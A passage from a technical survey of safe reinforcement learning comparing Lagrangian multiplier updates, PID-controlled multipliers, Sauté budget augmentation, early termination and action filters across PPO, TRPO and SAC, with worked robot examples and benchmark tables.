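Even if all these assumptions hold, the last policy of a run may not be safe. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. The best policy chooses at random between the two moves available in each state. But when both multipliers are below 1, the agent maximises L by returning to the third place as often as it can. When one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent maximises L by staying forever in the region that multiplier applies to. When both equal 1, every policy gives the same L, as at λ = 0.2 in the two-route example.

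The theorem in that paper therefore concerns the whole sequence of policies. With probability one, the long-run averages meet the constraints, and the average reward comes within a distance proportional to η of the optimum. Keeping only the latest policy after training loses this guarantee. The paper proposes giving the policy the multipliers as extra inputs and continuing to update the multipliers after training, so that the agent keeps switching between behaviours. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train such a policy. Drawing at random from all the saved policies would also work, but storing thousands of networks is impractical.

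### Rescaling the advantage

Implementations usually apply the price to the advantages:

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

The documentation for another library, SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, gives this formula for both the PPO and TRPO versions. SafePO keeps separate critics for reward and cost, as do Stooke and colleagues. When λ changes, the two critics' estimates only need to be reweighted, whereas a single critic for r − λc would be out of date.

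Stooke and colleagues divide by 1 + λ because a large λ otherwise produces very large gradients, which destabilise learning. This doesn't change which policy maximises L.

For TRPO, the division has no effect. It multiplies the gradient g by a constant k = 1/(1 + λ), and the step becomes

√( 2δ / (k²·gᵀH⁻¹g) ) · k·H⁻¹g = √( 2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g) ) · H⁻¹g,

as before. The line search checks only whether the surrogate improves and whether the KL divergence is within δ, and neither answer depends on k. Apart from numerical tolerances, TRPO takes the same step with and without rescaling.

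λ can therefore change the direction of a TRPO step but not lengthen it. In the two-parameter example used for CPO, the step lowers cost by 6.3 when λ = 1 and by 14.1 when λ = 10. Raising λ to 100 leaves the reduction at 14.1, because the step already points almost directly towards lower cost. Raising λ further only increases the time it takes to come back down.

PPO's clipped objective also scales with k, because clipping depends on the probability ratios, not the advantages. But PPO has no formula that fixes its step length, so under plain gradient ascent with λ = 4, the first step is five times longer without the division. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels a constant factor almost completely. When λ changes quickly, the average lags behind and the factor cancels less completely.

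Rescaling shrinks the advantages but not the other terms in PPO's loss. Many implementations include an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour to encourage exploration. In the earlier example of the robot at the edge of a hazard, the advantages are 0.6 for reward and 1 for cost if it drives straight, and −0.6 and −1 if it turns left. At λ = 4, the combined advantages are −3.4 and +3.4 without rescaling and −0.68 and +0.68 with it. If the entropy bonus has a weight of 1, which is unusually large, and we ignore clipping, the policy that maximises the objective drives straight with probability 0.1% without rescaling and 20% with it. Rescaling therefore makes the bonus relatively stronger as λ rises, when the robot most needs to stop taking risks.

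A critic that shares layers with the policy causes the same problem, because rescaling changes the balance between the policy loss and the critic loss. Stooke and colleagues used networks that shared parameters in this way. If the code standardises the combined advantages to a standard deviation of 1 before the update, k cancels and PPO behaves the same with or without the rescaling. Two programs called PPO-Lagrangian can therefore behave differently at the same λ.

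### Why the cost oscillates

The plain update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. By the time the cost reaches the limit, λ is too high, and the policy becomes too cautious. λ then falls too far.

A short run of the two-route example shows the cycle. Each policy update changes the probability of driving straight by at most 0.1, raising it if λ is below 0.2 and lowering it if λ is above 0.2. The robot starts with the best mixture, a 0.3 probability of driving straight, but λ starts at 0. The run uses η = 0.005. The last two columns use an improved rule that also responds to the current violation.

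| Update | Cost, plain rule | λ, plain rule | Cost, improved rule | λ, improved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.075 | 35 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.250 | 35 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 35 | 0.375 | 25 | 0.225 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.400 | 25 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.325 | 25 | 0.200 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.175 | 25 | 0.200 |
| 14 | 20 | 0.100 | 25 | 0.200 |
| 16 | 30 | 0.125 | 25 | 0.200 |
| 18 | 40 | 0.250 | 25 | 0.200 |
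| 20 | 30 | 0.325 | 25 | 0.200 |

From update 15 on, the plain rule repeats the same 12 updates forever. The cost averages exactly 25 and the return exactly 13, as expected from the theory of long-run averages, but the cost is above the limit in five of every 12 updates.

Halving the size of the policy step lowers the first peak from 45 to 40 and doubles the cycle length to 24 updates. An algorithm that immediately found the best policy for each λ would jump between costs of 10 and 60. PPO and TRPO move the policy at different speeds, so the same η can produce different oscillations in each.

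Stooke and colleagues explain the cycle with an older result by Platt and Barr. Let x be a single policy parameter, f(x) the negative return and g(x) the cost minus the limit. Gradient steps on x and λ then approximately follow

x″ + (f″ + λg″)·x′ + η·g·g′ = 0,

where the primes on x are rates of change over training and those on f and g are derivatives with respect to x. This is the equation of an oscillator such as a weight on a spring, and the bracket is the friction. If extra risk brings less and less extra return, f″ is positive and the swings die out. In the two-route example, return and cost are both linear in the probability of driving straight, so there is no friction.

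A policy that learns slowly also adds delay. In one experiment in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, it took about 382,000 iterations for a multiplier to pass the value at which the best policy changes. The multiplier then kept growing until the learned policy switched, around iteration 390,000.

The optimizer used to update λ also affects how quickly it grows. SafePO uses Adam, starting λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. If the first measured cost is 50 and the limit is 25, the plain rule would raise λ by 0.875, but Adam's first step is only 0.035, whatever the size of the violation. If the violation stays constant, λ takes about 29 updates to reach 1.

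### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers often control a temperature or a speed with three terms, which respond to the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the rate of change (derivative). Stooke and colleagues observe that the plain multiplier update is purely integral control. They add the other two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Here Δ is the measured cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ, which can't fall below zero, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the plain rule with a learning rate of K_I.

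The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost crosses the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls. In the oscillator equation, it adds K_P·(g′)², which is never negative, to the friction. The improved rule in the table has K_P = 0.01 and settles by update 8, after a peak of 40. Adding the derivative term with K_D = 0.01 lowers the peak to 35, because λ starts rising faster while the cost is still climbing. The integral term is still needed because the other two vanish once the cost is steady at the limit, where λ must not fall to zero.

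Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks, using a clipped PPO surrogate for both reward and cost. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and averaged four runs per setting. Adding proportional control reduced total constraint violation during training on all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. A high K_I without proportional control also stopped the oscillations, but it lowered the return, apparently because λ swung between extremes and left the agent little time to learn from the reward. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, adding derivative control removed the overshoot that remained with proportional and integral control.

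The right gains depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards are ten times larger, λ has to be ten times larger too. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 gives both equal influence. With this correction, training looked nearly the same when they multiplied or divided the rewards by ten. A version that compared the KL divergences produced by separate reward and cost updates also worked, but less uniformly.

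The controller needs only the measured cost, so it can attach to any base algorithm. The best gains can differ between algorithms, because they depend on how quickly the cost responds to λ. There are also more settings to choose. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* lists the three gains, a delay for the derivative, two smoothing factors and a maximum penalty.

### 2,480 runs on one base algorithm

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues ran the largest test of these update rules in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026). They trained PPO on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best fixed λ, the plain update and PID control at two cost limits per task. With ten seeds per setting, this came to 2,480 runs of 35 million steps.

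The best fixed λ is the value at which the smoothed cost curve crosses the cost limit, and it varied by task. The table gives the return and cost over the last 5% of training for a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Best fixed λ | Plain update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Point Goal | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Point Button | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
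| Point Push | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Walker2d | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 |
| Ant | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |

No method was best in all 16 combinations of task and limit. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, the plain update had the highest return in seven combinations, PID control in six and the best fixed λ in two. In the remaining combination, Point Goal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. The ranking also changed between limits on the same task, so a comparison at one limit may not hold at another.

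The fixed multipliers often missed their target by a wide margin. On Hopper, the plain update earned 30% more return than the best fixed λ and used almost the whole cost budget, although in theory training with the right fixed λ should do as well as learning it. Smoothing of the cost curve explains part of such differences. Spoor and colleagues also point to the different paths training takes when λ changes during the run. This fits the earlier doubt about near-optimal solutions, because the path would matter much less if PPO reliably found the best policy for a given λ.

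With PID control, average cost exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 combinations, compared with four for the plain update. This is weaker evidence against PID control than it seems, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that setting, a violation of 25 adds just 0.0025 to λ through the proportional term. Stooke and colleagues used K_P values of 0.25 and 1 in their main comparison. Even if their scaling of costs by a tenth also applied to the controller, those gains were at least 250 times larger. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strong proportional control.

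All 2,480 runs used PPO, with a clip range of 0.2, a KL target of 0.02 and no entropy bonus. They don't test whether the same fixed λ gives the same cost under TRPO, whether the plain update and PID control would rank the same way there, or how rescaling interacts with an entropy bonus. A small test with SAC on Point Circle, using 15 multipliers and five seeds, produced a different trade-off between return and cost, so results from PPO may not hold for other algorithms. A matched comparison with TRPO would need little new code, since OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists PID versions of both PPO and TRPO.

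## Safety through a modified environment

A Lagrange multiplier controls average cost, so single episodes can still go far over the limit. Changing the environment can apply the limit to every episode without changing the learner's code. The designer writes a wrapper, a small program between the simulator and the learner that alters the observations and rewards the learner receives.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

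Sauté RL (from "safety augmented"), by Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining cost budget z to the robot's observations. The budget starts at z_0 = d and follows

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ_c,

where c_t is the cost of step t and γ_c is a discount factor for cost. If γ_c is below 1, the division enlarges the remaining budget a little at each step, because later costs count for less. The experiments used γ_c = 1, so z was simply the limit minus the cost so far, which the code divides by d to make it start at 1.

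The wrapper also changes the reward. While z_t is zero or more, the robot receives its usual reward. Costs are never negative, so once the budget is overspent, z_t stays negative and the robot receives −Δ at every remaining step, whatever it does.

In this invented episode of six steps, the limit is 2 and Δ is 5. The robot drives through a hazard to reach a goal worth 6.

| Step | Budget before | Cost | Usual reward | Modified reward | Budget after |
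|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 6 | −5 | −1 |

The usual return is 11 and the modified return is −6. A robot that left the hazard at step 4 and earned nothing afterwards would have a modified return of 3, so leaving is better. If Δ were below 0.5, driving on would give the higher modified return. The formula checks the budget before each step, so the step that breaks the limit keeps its reward, and breaking the limit on the last step of an episode carries no penalty. The wrapper lets the robot exceed the budget and only discourages it through the reward, whereas a shield blocks unsafe actions.

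The policy needs z as an input because the best action can depend on it. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes two safe paths that cross each other as they pass through a hazard. Switching paths at the crossing breaks the limit, so the best action there depends on how much cost the robot has already accumulated. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives a similar example for episodes that must stop once the cost exceeds the budget. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the observations on a double-pendulum task but kept the penalty, the policy left much of the budget unused and did much worse at the task.

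### What Sauté proves

The theorems concern optimal policies of the modified problem. For any finite penalty, an optimal policy needs only the current state and budget to choose its actions. As the penalty grows, the optimal value converges to that of the problem with an infinite penalty. If an optimal policy of the infinite-penalty problem has a finite expected loss, it stays within the limit with probability one, because any positive chance of overspending would make that loss infinite. It also performs at least as well as any other policy that stays within the limit with probability one.

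These results assume bounded task costs that meet a weak continuity condition, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state, budget and action. Sootla and colleagues call these assumptions mild. The hazard robot strictly violates the last one, because its cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard and the next budget jumps with it. This is probably a technicality, because the condition always holds in finite problems. A more practical limitation is that the guarantee offers no protection if no policy can stay within the limit with certainty. Sootla and colleagues kept the hazards in fixed positions in their navigation tests to avoid such unsolvable tasks.

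Training has to use a finite penalty, so even an optimal policy may break the limit. Suppose a shortcut gains 5 in reward but has a 1% chance of exceeding the budget with 100 steps left. With a penalty of Δ = 1 per step, the expected penalty is 1, so the shortcut is optimal unless exceeding the budget also loses a lot of reward.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that requiring a constraint to hold with probability one can cause problems for dynamic programming, and probably for deep reinforcement learning too. It also points out that Sauté mixes two discount factors. Sauté's default settings use 1 for cost and 0.99 for reward, so a hazard step today uses a full unit of budget, but a penalty 500 steps away has a weight of only 0.7% in today's value.

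The theorems hold for any base algorithm that solves the modified problem exactly, because they describe the solution rather than how to find it. PPO, TRPO and SAC only solve it approximately, and the theorems give no bound for approximate solutions. CPO's bound is loose, but it does apply to individual updates.

In the two-route example, the detour returns 10 and stays within the limit of 25, while the straight route exceeds it. Suppose the straight route reaches the limit halfway through the episode, after earning 10, and the penalty is 0.1 for each of the remaining 500 steps. The modified return is then 10 for the detour and −40 for the straight route. A policy whose modified return is within 5 of the best could still take the straight route in 10% of episodes. Raising the penalty to 1 lowers this to 1%, but only if the learner's error stays at 5, and errors usually grow with the size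 of the rewards. The base algorithm therefore affects safety, because the closer it gets to the best modified return, the less often its policy can take the unsafe route.

### Tests on five base algorithms

Sootla and colleagues first applied Sauté to PPO, TRPO and SAC on one task, swinging up a pendulum while limiting its time near an unsafe angle, with a limit of 30. They trained each method with five seeds and tested each final policy on 100 episodes. Each of the three Sauté versions stayed within the limit in all 500 test episodes, whereas the Lagrangian versions and CPO all exceeded it in some episodes. Even with no violations in 500 episodes, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

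Sauté SAC performed best overall, while the difference between the Sauté and Lagrangian versions was smallest for TRPO. However, SAC's networks had 256 units per layer, and PPO's and TRPO's had 64. When Sootla and colleagues gave SAC the smaller networks, Sauté SAC was still safer than Lagrangian SAC but performed worse than with the larger ones, so some of SAC's lead may come from network size. Sootla and colleagues also tried MBPO and PETS, which learn a model of the environment. Both stayed within the limit but lost some performance.

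The remaining tests used only TRPO, partly to allow a fair comparison with CPO, so the evidence that Sauté works on very different base algorithms comes from a single, fairly simple task. The table below covers a robot arm and two robots that must get past a fixed hazard to reach a goal. Each entry gives the return, the average cost and the 99th percentile of cost, all from episodes recorded during training.

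| Task and limit | Sauté TRPO | TRPO-Lag | CPO | Plain TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 10 | −61.4 / 4.5 / 9.1 | −61.2 / 6.4 / 14.9 | −60.9 / 10.0 / 13.2 | −60.9 / 18.2 / 19.4 |
| Point Goal, 20 | 2.77 / 0.2 / 0 | 2.96 / 19.2 / 55 | 2.93 / 17.9 / 58 | 2.89 / 16.2 / 55 |
| Car Goal, about 20 | 2.81 / 0.2 / 0 | 2.91 / 16.7 / 64 | 2.91 / 16.8 / 73 | 2.96 / 19.9 / 68 |

Sauté nearly eliminated episodes with any cost and reduced return only slightly. On Car Goal, at most 1% of its episodes had any cost. But the average cost across all episodes was 0.22, so those few must have averaged about 22, and some therefore exceeded the limit.

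The two navigation tasks are a weak test of CPO and TRPO-Lag. Sootla and colleagues set the limit near plain TRPO's average cost, so the constraint on average cost was already satisfied and there was almost nothing to correct. They also tuned Sauté TRPO on these tasks but left the other methods at their default settings.

Sauté adds one setting to the base algorithm, the size of the penalty. In theory, the penalty should be as large as possible, but in practice the algorithm learns less well when it is very large. On the double pendulum, with a cost limit of 40, the average return rose from 74.9 without a penalty to 84.0 with a penalty of 1,000, then fell to 76.4 with a penalty of 100,000. The 95th percentile of cost stayed below 40 throughout. Episodes with unusually high costs became rarer as the penalty rose to 100 but more common at 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute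 to numerical problems.

### Changing the budget during training

Sauté does not address violations during training. In their paper on safe exploration, Sootla and colleagues introduced Simmer, which starts with a strict budget and gradually relaxes it. They had noticed that lower budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training.

The simplest version changes the safety budget on a fixed schedule. Another uses a proportional-integral controller to adjust the budget based on the difference between the scheduled budget and the measured cost. A third uses Q-learning to decide whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. On the pendulum, both adaptive versions reduced the number of episodes with safety violations during Sauté PPO training, although neither prevented an initial burst of violations. The proportional-integral controller did better than Q-learning, but it needs a sensible schedule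 in advance.

For limits on average cost, Sootla and colleagues combined the schedule and the budget observation with PPO and a PID-controlled multiplier. They raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 on six Safety Gym tasks. The cost rate over training was 22% to 30% lower than with the multiplier alone. On Point Goal, the cost rate was 0.0177, compared with 0.0251 for the multiplier alone, and the return was 25.2, compared with 26.2. On Car Goal, the return was 24.0, compared with 27.5.

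Most of this reduction may come from the stricter limits. If the four budgets applied for equal lengths of time, they would average 17.5 per episode of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.0175, which is almost exactly the rate measured on Point Goal. The schedule still achieved its purpose, but the result doesn't suggest that it made PPO better at staying within a given limit. Sootla and colleagues concede that Simmer has no provable guarantee and needs more data because it learns a series of policies.

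### Ending the episode

A wrapper can also end the episode when the budget is used up. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a final reward r_e at that point. It proves that, for deterministic problems, the optimal policy is the same as in the constrained problem if r_e is low enough. If r_e is too high, the agent can gain by ending the episode early. For example, if every step gives a reward of −0.1 and 20 steps remain, stopping with r_e = 0 avoids a total reward of −2.

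Early termination avoids wasting steps after a violation. In finite deterministic problems, ending the episode when the agent enters an unsafe state can lower the worst-case reward lost during learning by a factor of at least |S|/(|S| − |S_c| + 1), where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| is the number of unsafe ones. With 40 unsafe states out of 100, this factor is about 1.6.

Sun and colleagues say that any standard algorithm can solve the modified problem, naming TD3 (an off-policy algorithm), SAC, PPO and TRPO, but their experiments show that the choice can still matter. If episodes keep ending near the start, the agent sees only a small part of the environment and generalises poorly to the rest. To address this, they gave TD3 a recurrent network that summarises the most recent states, actions and rewards. In an easy maze bordered by lava, the recurrent version succeeded in 10 out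 of 10 runs, compared with 2 for plain TD3, 4 for CPO and 3 for PPO-Lag. In a hard maze, the numbers were 8, 2, 0 and 1. The recurrent version's advantage over plain TD3 was especially large when every episode started in the same place, which supports their explanation.

A stricter rule ends the episode at the first cost, even when the task allows a budget. On a car navigation task, this rule led to lower cost and higher reward than giving the policy its remaining budget and time, which is the exact version of the modified problem. The exact version is therefore not always the easiest to learn.

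### Replacing TRPO with PPO

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used Sauté and Simmer as baselines for a method that switches between raising reward and lowering cost. In the main comparison, both baselines ran on TRPO with six seeds, ten million steps and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes.

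| Task | Sauté on TRPO | Simmer on TRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 56.3% / 14.3 | 85.8% / 12.3 | 25.8% / 19.2 |
| Car Goal | 57.5% / 17.5 | 69.8% / 15.6 | 25.7% / 22.9 |
| Point Circle | 99.2% / 41.3 | 91.5% / 40.8 | 77.5% / 47.2 |
| Car Circle | 99.8% / 14.3 | 97.7% / 14.5 | 57.8% / 18.2 |

On the two Goal tasks, Sauté aims for safety with probability one but broke the limit in more than 40% of late training episodes.

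To test how much of this comes from the optimiser, Chemingui and colleagues replaced TRPO with PPO in both Sauté and Simmer and, in an appendix, compared them with PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag. The Lagrangian methods' costs stayed above the limit for long periods. Sauté and Simmer on PPO exceeded it by less, but still frequently. Chemingui and colleagues conclude that their own method keeps to the limit more reliably than these alternatives.

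So the violations aren't specific to TRPO. But the experiment doesn't show how much changing the optimiser matters, because there is no table for the PPO versions of Sauté and Simmer, and the written conclusion compares them with the Lagrangian methods rather than with the TRPO versions. All the baselines also used default settings from OmniSafe, whose benchmark includes these methods, and a penalty that suits TRPO may not suit PPO.

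Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, had even less success on Point Goal. They tried four Sauté-style combinations of budget and penalty. As they tightened the constraint, the return approached zero, while the worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost above about 130, against a limit of 25. Three other kinds of constraint failed in the same way, which suggests that the problem is the difficulty of the task more than the wrapper. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot needs to go.

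### Where the base algorithm still matters

The reward changes abruptly when the budget runs out, and the critic has to learn this. Suppose the hazard robot earns 0.02 per step, has 500 steps left and faces a penalty of 1 per step once it exceeds the budget. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future return is about 2 when the remaining budget is zero, and about −99 after one more hazard step. Those two states differ by only 0.04 in Sauté's rescaled budget. A neural network tends to smooth out such a sharp drop, which could make the robot too cautious when the budget is nearly spent or too willing to enter hazards when it reaches zero.

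This error probably affects SAC more directly, because its policy follows the critic's estimates of which actions are best. PPO and TRPO combine the critic's estimates with rewards from the latest episodes, which corrects part of the error. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adjusts the reward more smoothly and bounds the size of the adjustment at each step, which might help all three algorithms.

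PPO and TRPO may also react differently to large penalties. Suppose 1% of the advantages in a batch are near −100 and the rest are around 1 in size. Standardising them divides everything by about 10, which makes the task signal weak compared with, for example, an entropy bonus. PPO's clipping stops a sample with a very negative advantage from pushing its action's probability down further once that probability has fallen by 20%. TRPO has no such cutoff for individual samples, so a few actions that exceed the safety budget could use up much of the KL divergence it allows per update.

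Exploration also affects PPO and TRPO differently from SAC. If an untrained robot uses up its safety budget after 200 of 1,000 steps, 80% of the steps in an on-policy batch carry the same penalty whatever the robot does, so PPO and TRPO learn nothing about the task from them. Later in training, the robot rarely exceeds its budget. SAC, unlike PPO and TRPO, can keep learning from these rare events because it stores past data.

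However, SAC's stored data can become outdated when Simmer changes the budget. With the rescaled budget, one hazard step uses a tenth of a limit of 10 but only a twenty-fifth of a limit of 25. SAC would then learn the wrong budget update from old transitions unless the code recalculated them. PPO and TRPO avoid this problem because they discard each batch.

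## Blocking or correcting unsafe actions

Sauté's wrapper only discourages unsafe actions, whereas an action filter stops the robot from executing them, whichever algorithm trains the policy. But the filter also changes the data the algorithm learns from, which affects PPO and SAC differently.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses a function φ(s,a) to describe filters. The function is 1 if a check has proved action a safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The check may reject some safe actions but must never pass an unsafe one.

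Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With a finite list of actions, the filter rescales the probabilities of the safe ones:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s,a)·π(a|s) / Σ_b φ(s,b)·π(b|s).

If the policy gives driving straight a probability of 0.5, left 0.3 and right 0.2, and driving straight is unsafe, the robot goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4.

Replacement checks the action after the policy has chosen it:

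a_exec = a if φ(s,a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise.

The substitute ψ(s) is either a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller, such as one that brakes.

Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one:

a_exec = the action b that minimises ‖a − b‖ subject to φ(s,b) = 1.

Suppose steering commands run from −1 to 1, only those between −0.5 and 0.5 are safe, and the policy proposes 0.8. Projection executes 0.5, and random replacement executes a random command from the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues also propose a mask for continuous actions that scales the whole range down to the safe range, so 0.8 becomes 0.4. The mask also changes safe proposals, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, and requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre.

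The three filters change how the robot explores. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the robot tries the edge far more often than the interior. Random replacement swaps each unsafe proposal for a safe action, with every safe action equally likely.

### Where the safe set comes from

The filter needs a set of safe states in which the robot can always remain, and it has to reject any action that might leave this set. Checking only the next state is not enough, because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a robot that is 1 metre from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second hasn't hit anything yet. But if its brakes can slow it by only 1 metre per second each second, it needs 2 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever action it takes.

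One way to find such a set is model checking, which turns written rules and a model of the environment into a finite automaton and checks every action against it. Filters built this way are usually called shields. The results are exact, but building the automaton takes time exponential in the number of states, so the method suits small, discrete problems.

Reachability analysis computes all the states the system could enter under bounded disturbances. Its Hamilton–Jacobi version can find the largest possible safe set, but only for systems with about four to six state variables. Versions that track simple shapes scale better but describe the safe set less flexibly.

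A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. The filter requires

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η)·h(s_t), with η between 0 and 1.

If h is the distance to a hazard and η is 0.1, a robot 1 metre away may come no closer than 0.9 metres in the next step, 0.81 in the one after, and so on, so it never reaches the hazard. When actions affect the motion linearly, finding the permitted action closest to the proposed one is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every step, but finding a valid h is hard.

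Predictive control searches at each step for a sequence of actions that respects all the limits and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. If it finds none, the robot continues with the plan from the previous step.

All these methods can also enforce a total budget, provided that the remaining budget is part of the state.

### Why the guarantee holds for any learner

The proof is a short induction. The robot starts in the safe set. Every action the filter passes leads only to states in that set, and the filter would pass at least one action in each of those states, so the robot never leaves. This argument does not depend on the policy, so the policy can come from any algorithm.

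The premises all concern the filter. Its model must cover everything the real system can do, including disturbances, and sensor errors must stay within known bounds. The filter must also find a safe action in time. Krasowski and colleagues needed a backup action when they used projection, because small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) extends the argument from safety to reward. It assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system outside the largest possible safe set. Treating this filter as part of the environment gives an ordinary decision problem with fixed rules, so any algorithm that converges on such problems also converges on this one. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in that problem, then running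 the policy through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

A small learning error could make a policy unsafe under Sauté, but behind a perfect filter it only lowers return. However, the theorem doesn't prove convergence for algorithms that lack a convergence proof, and ε can differ greatly between base algorithms. The theorem also requires the filter to stay the same throughout training. An overcautious filter still keeps the robot safe, but it may rule out the best safe policy and, in the extreme case, make the robot stand still.

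### Four ways to record a step

Suppose the policy proposes driving straight, but the filter makes the robot steer left. The algorithm then has to choose which action to store with the reward and the next state. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to record such a step.

| Scheme | Recorded action | Recorded reward | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | straight | as received | on-policy and off-policy |
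| Proposed with penalty | straight | as received, minus a penalty | on-policy and off-policy |
| Executed | left | as received | off-policy |
| Both | straight, then left in a second record | with the penalty for straight, without it for left | off-policy |

PPO and TRPO assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions. Recording the proposed action rather than the executed one keeps this true. The filter then counts as part of the environment, and the theory of on-policy updates still applies. A limit on the KL divergence between two policies' proposed actions also limits the divergence between their executed actions, because passing both policies through the same fixed filter can't increase it.

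Recording the executed action describes what happened more accurately, but PPO then computes its probability ratio for an action that the policy did not choose. Suppose that in some state the old policy proposes driving straight with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and the filter turns every "straight" into "left". The robot always steers left, whatever the policy proposes, so there is nothing to learn in this state. Now suppose the critic overrates the state by 1, so that every sample gets an estimated advantage of −1, and let p be the new probability of proposing left.

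With the proposed action, the 90 "straight" samples have a ratio of (1 − p)/0.9 and the 10 "left" samples a ratio of p/0.1. Before clipping, the surrogate is

−[ 0.9·(1 − p)/0.9 + 0.1·p/0.1 ] = −1,

whatever p is. The critic's error cancels and the policy stays where it is.

When PPO uses the executed action, all 100 samples have the ratio p/0.1, and the surrogate is −10p. PPO lowers p to 0.08, where clipping removes the gradient, so the policy proposes the unsafe action more often. If the critic's error persisted for five updates, p would fall to about 0.03. An error of the opposite sign would raise p instead. The critic's error changes p because PPO divides by 0.1, even though the filter made the robot steer left with probability 1.

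A mask avoids this problem if the code computes the ratio from the masked probabilities. In this example, those probabilities are 1 before and after the update, so the ratio is 1.

Penalizing overrides trains the policy to avoid actions that trigger them. With a penalty of 1 per override, the average penalty is 0.9, so an accurate critic gives "straight" an advantage of −0.1 and "left" one of +0.9. The surrogate becomes p − 0.1, so PPO raises p. Recording both actions adds this useful signal but keeps the faulty samples.

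### Off-policy learners and the slope of the critic

Off-policy algorithms can learn from the executed action because a critic of the form Q(s,a) estimates what follows from an action, whether the policy or the filter chose it. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a critic trained on executed actions estimates the value of the filtered policy. This requires the action assumed for the next state to pass through the filter too. Deep Q-networks (DQN), an off-policy method for finite sets of actions, can meet this requirement by choosing the best next action from only the safe ones.

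A critic trained only on executed actions has no data on unsafe ones, but SAC and TD3 improve their policies by following the critic's gradient at the action the policy proposes, which may be unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to handle this. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the critic learns the value of proposed actions. The other makes the filter the last layer of the policy, so the gradient passes through the projection.

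Both approaches suffer from action aliasing, where the filter maps different proposed actions to the same safe action. In the steering example, proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 all become 0.5 and earn the same reward. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic is flat across these proposals and provides no gradient back to the safe range. If the filter is part of the policy, the projection itself has zero slope there, which is worse because a real critic is never perfectly flat.

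Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions make identical updates in A2C, a simple on-policy relative of PPO, because A2C's critic estimates the value of states, not actions, and its gradient uses the probability of the proposed action in both versions. The paper doesn't analyze PPO, but the same reasoning seems to apply if PPO computes its ratio for the proposed action.

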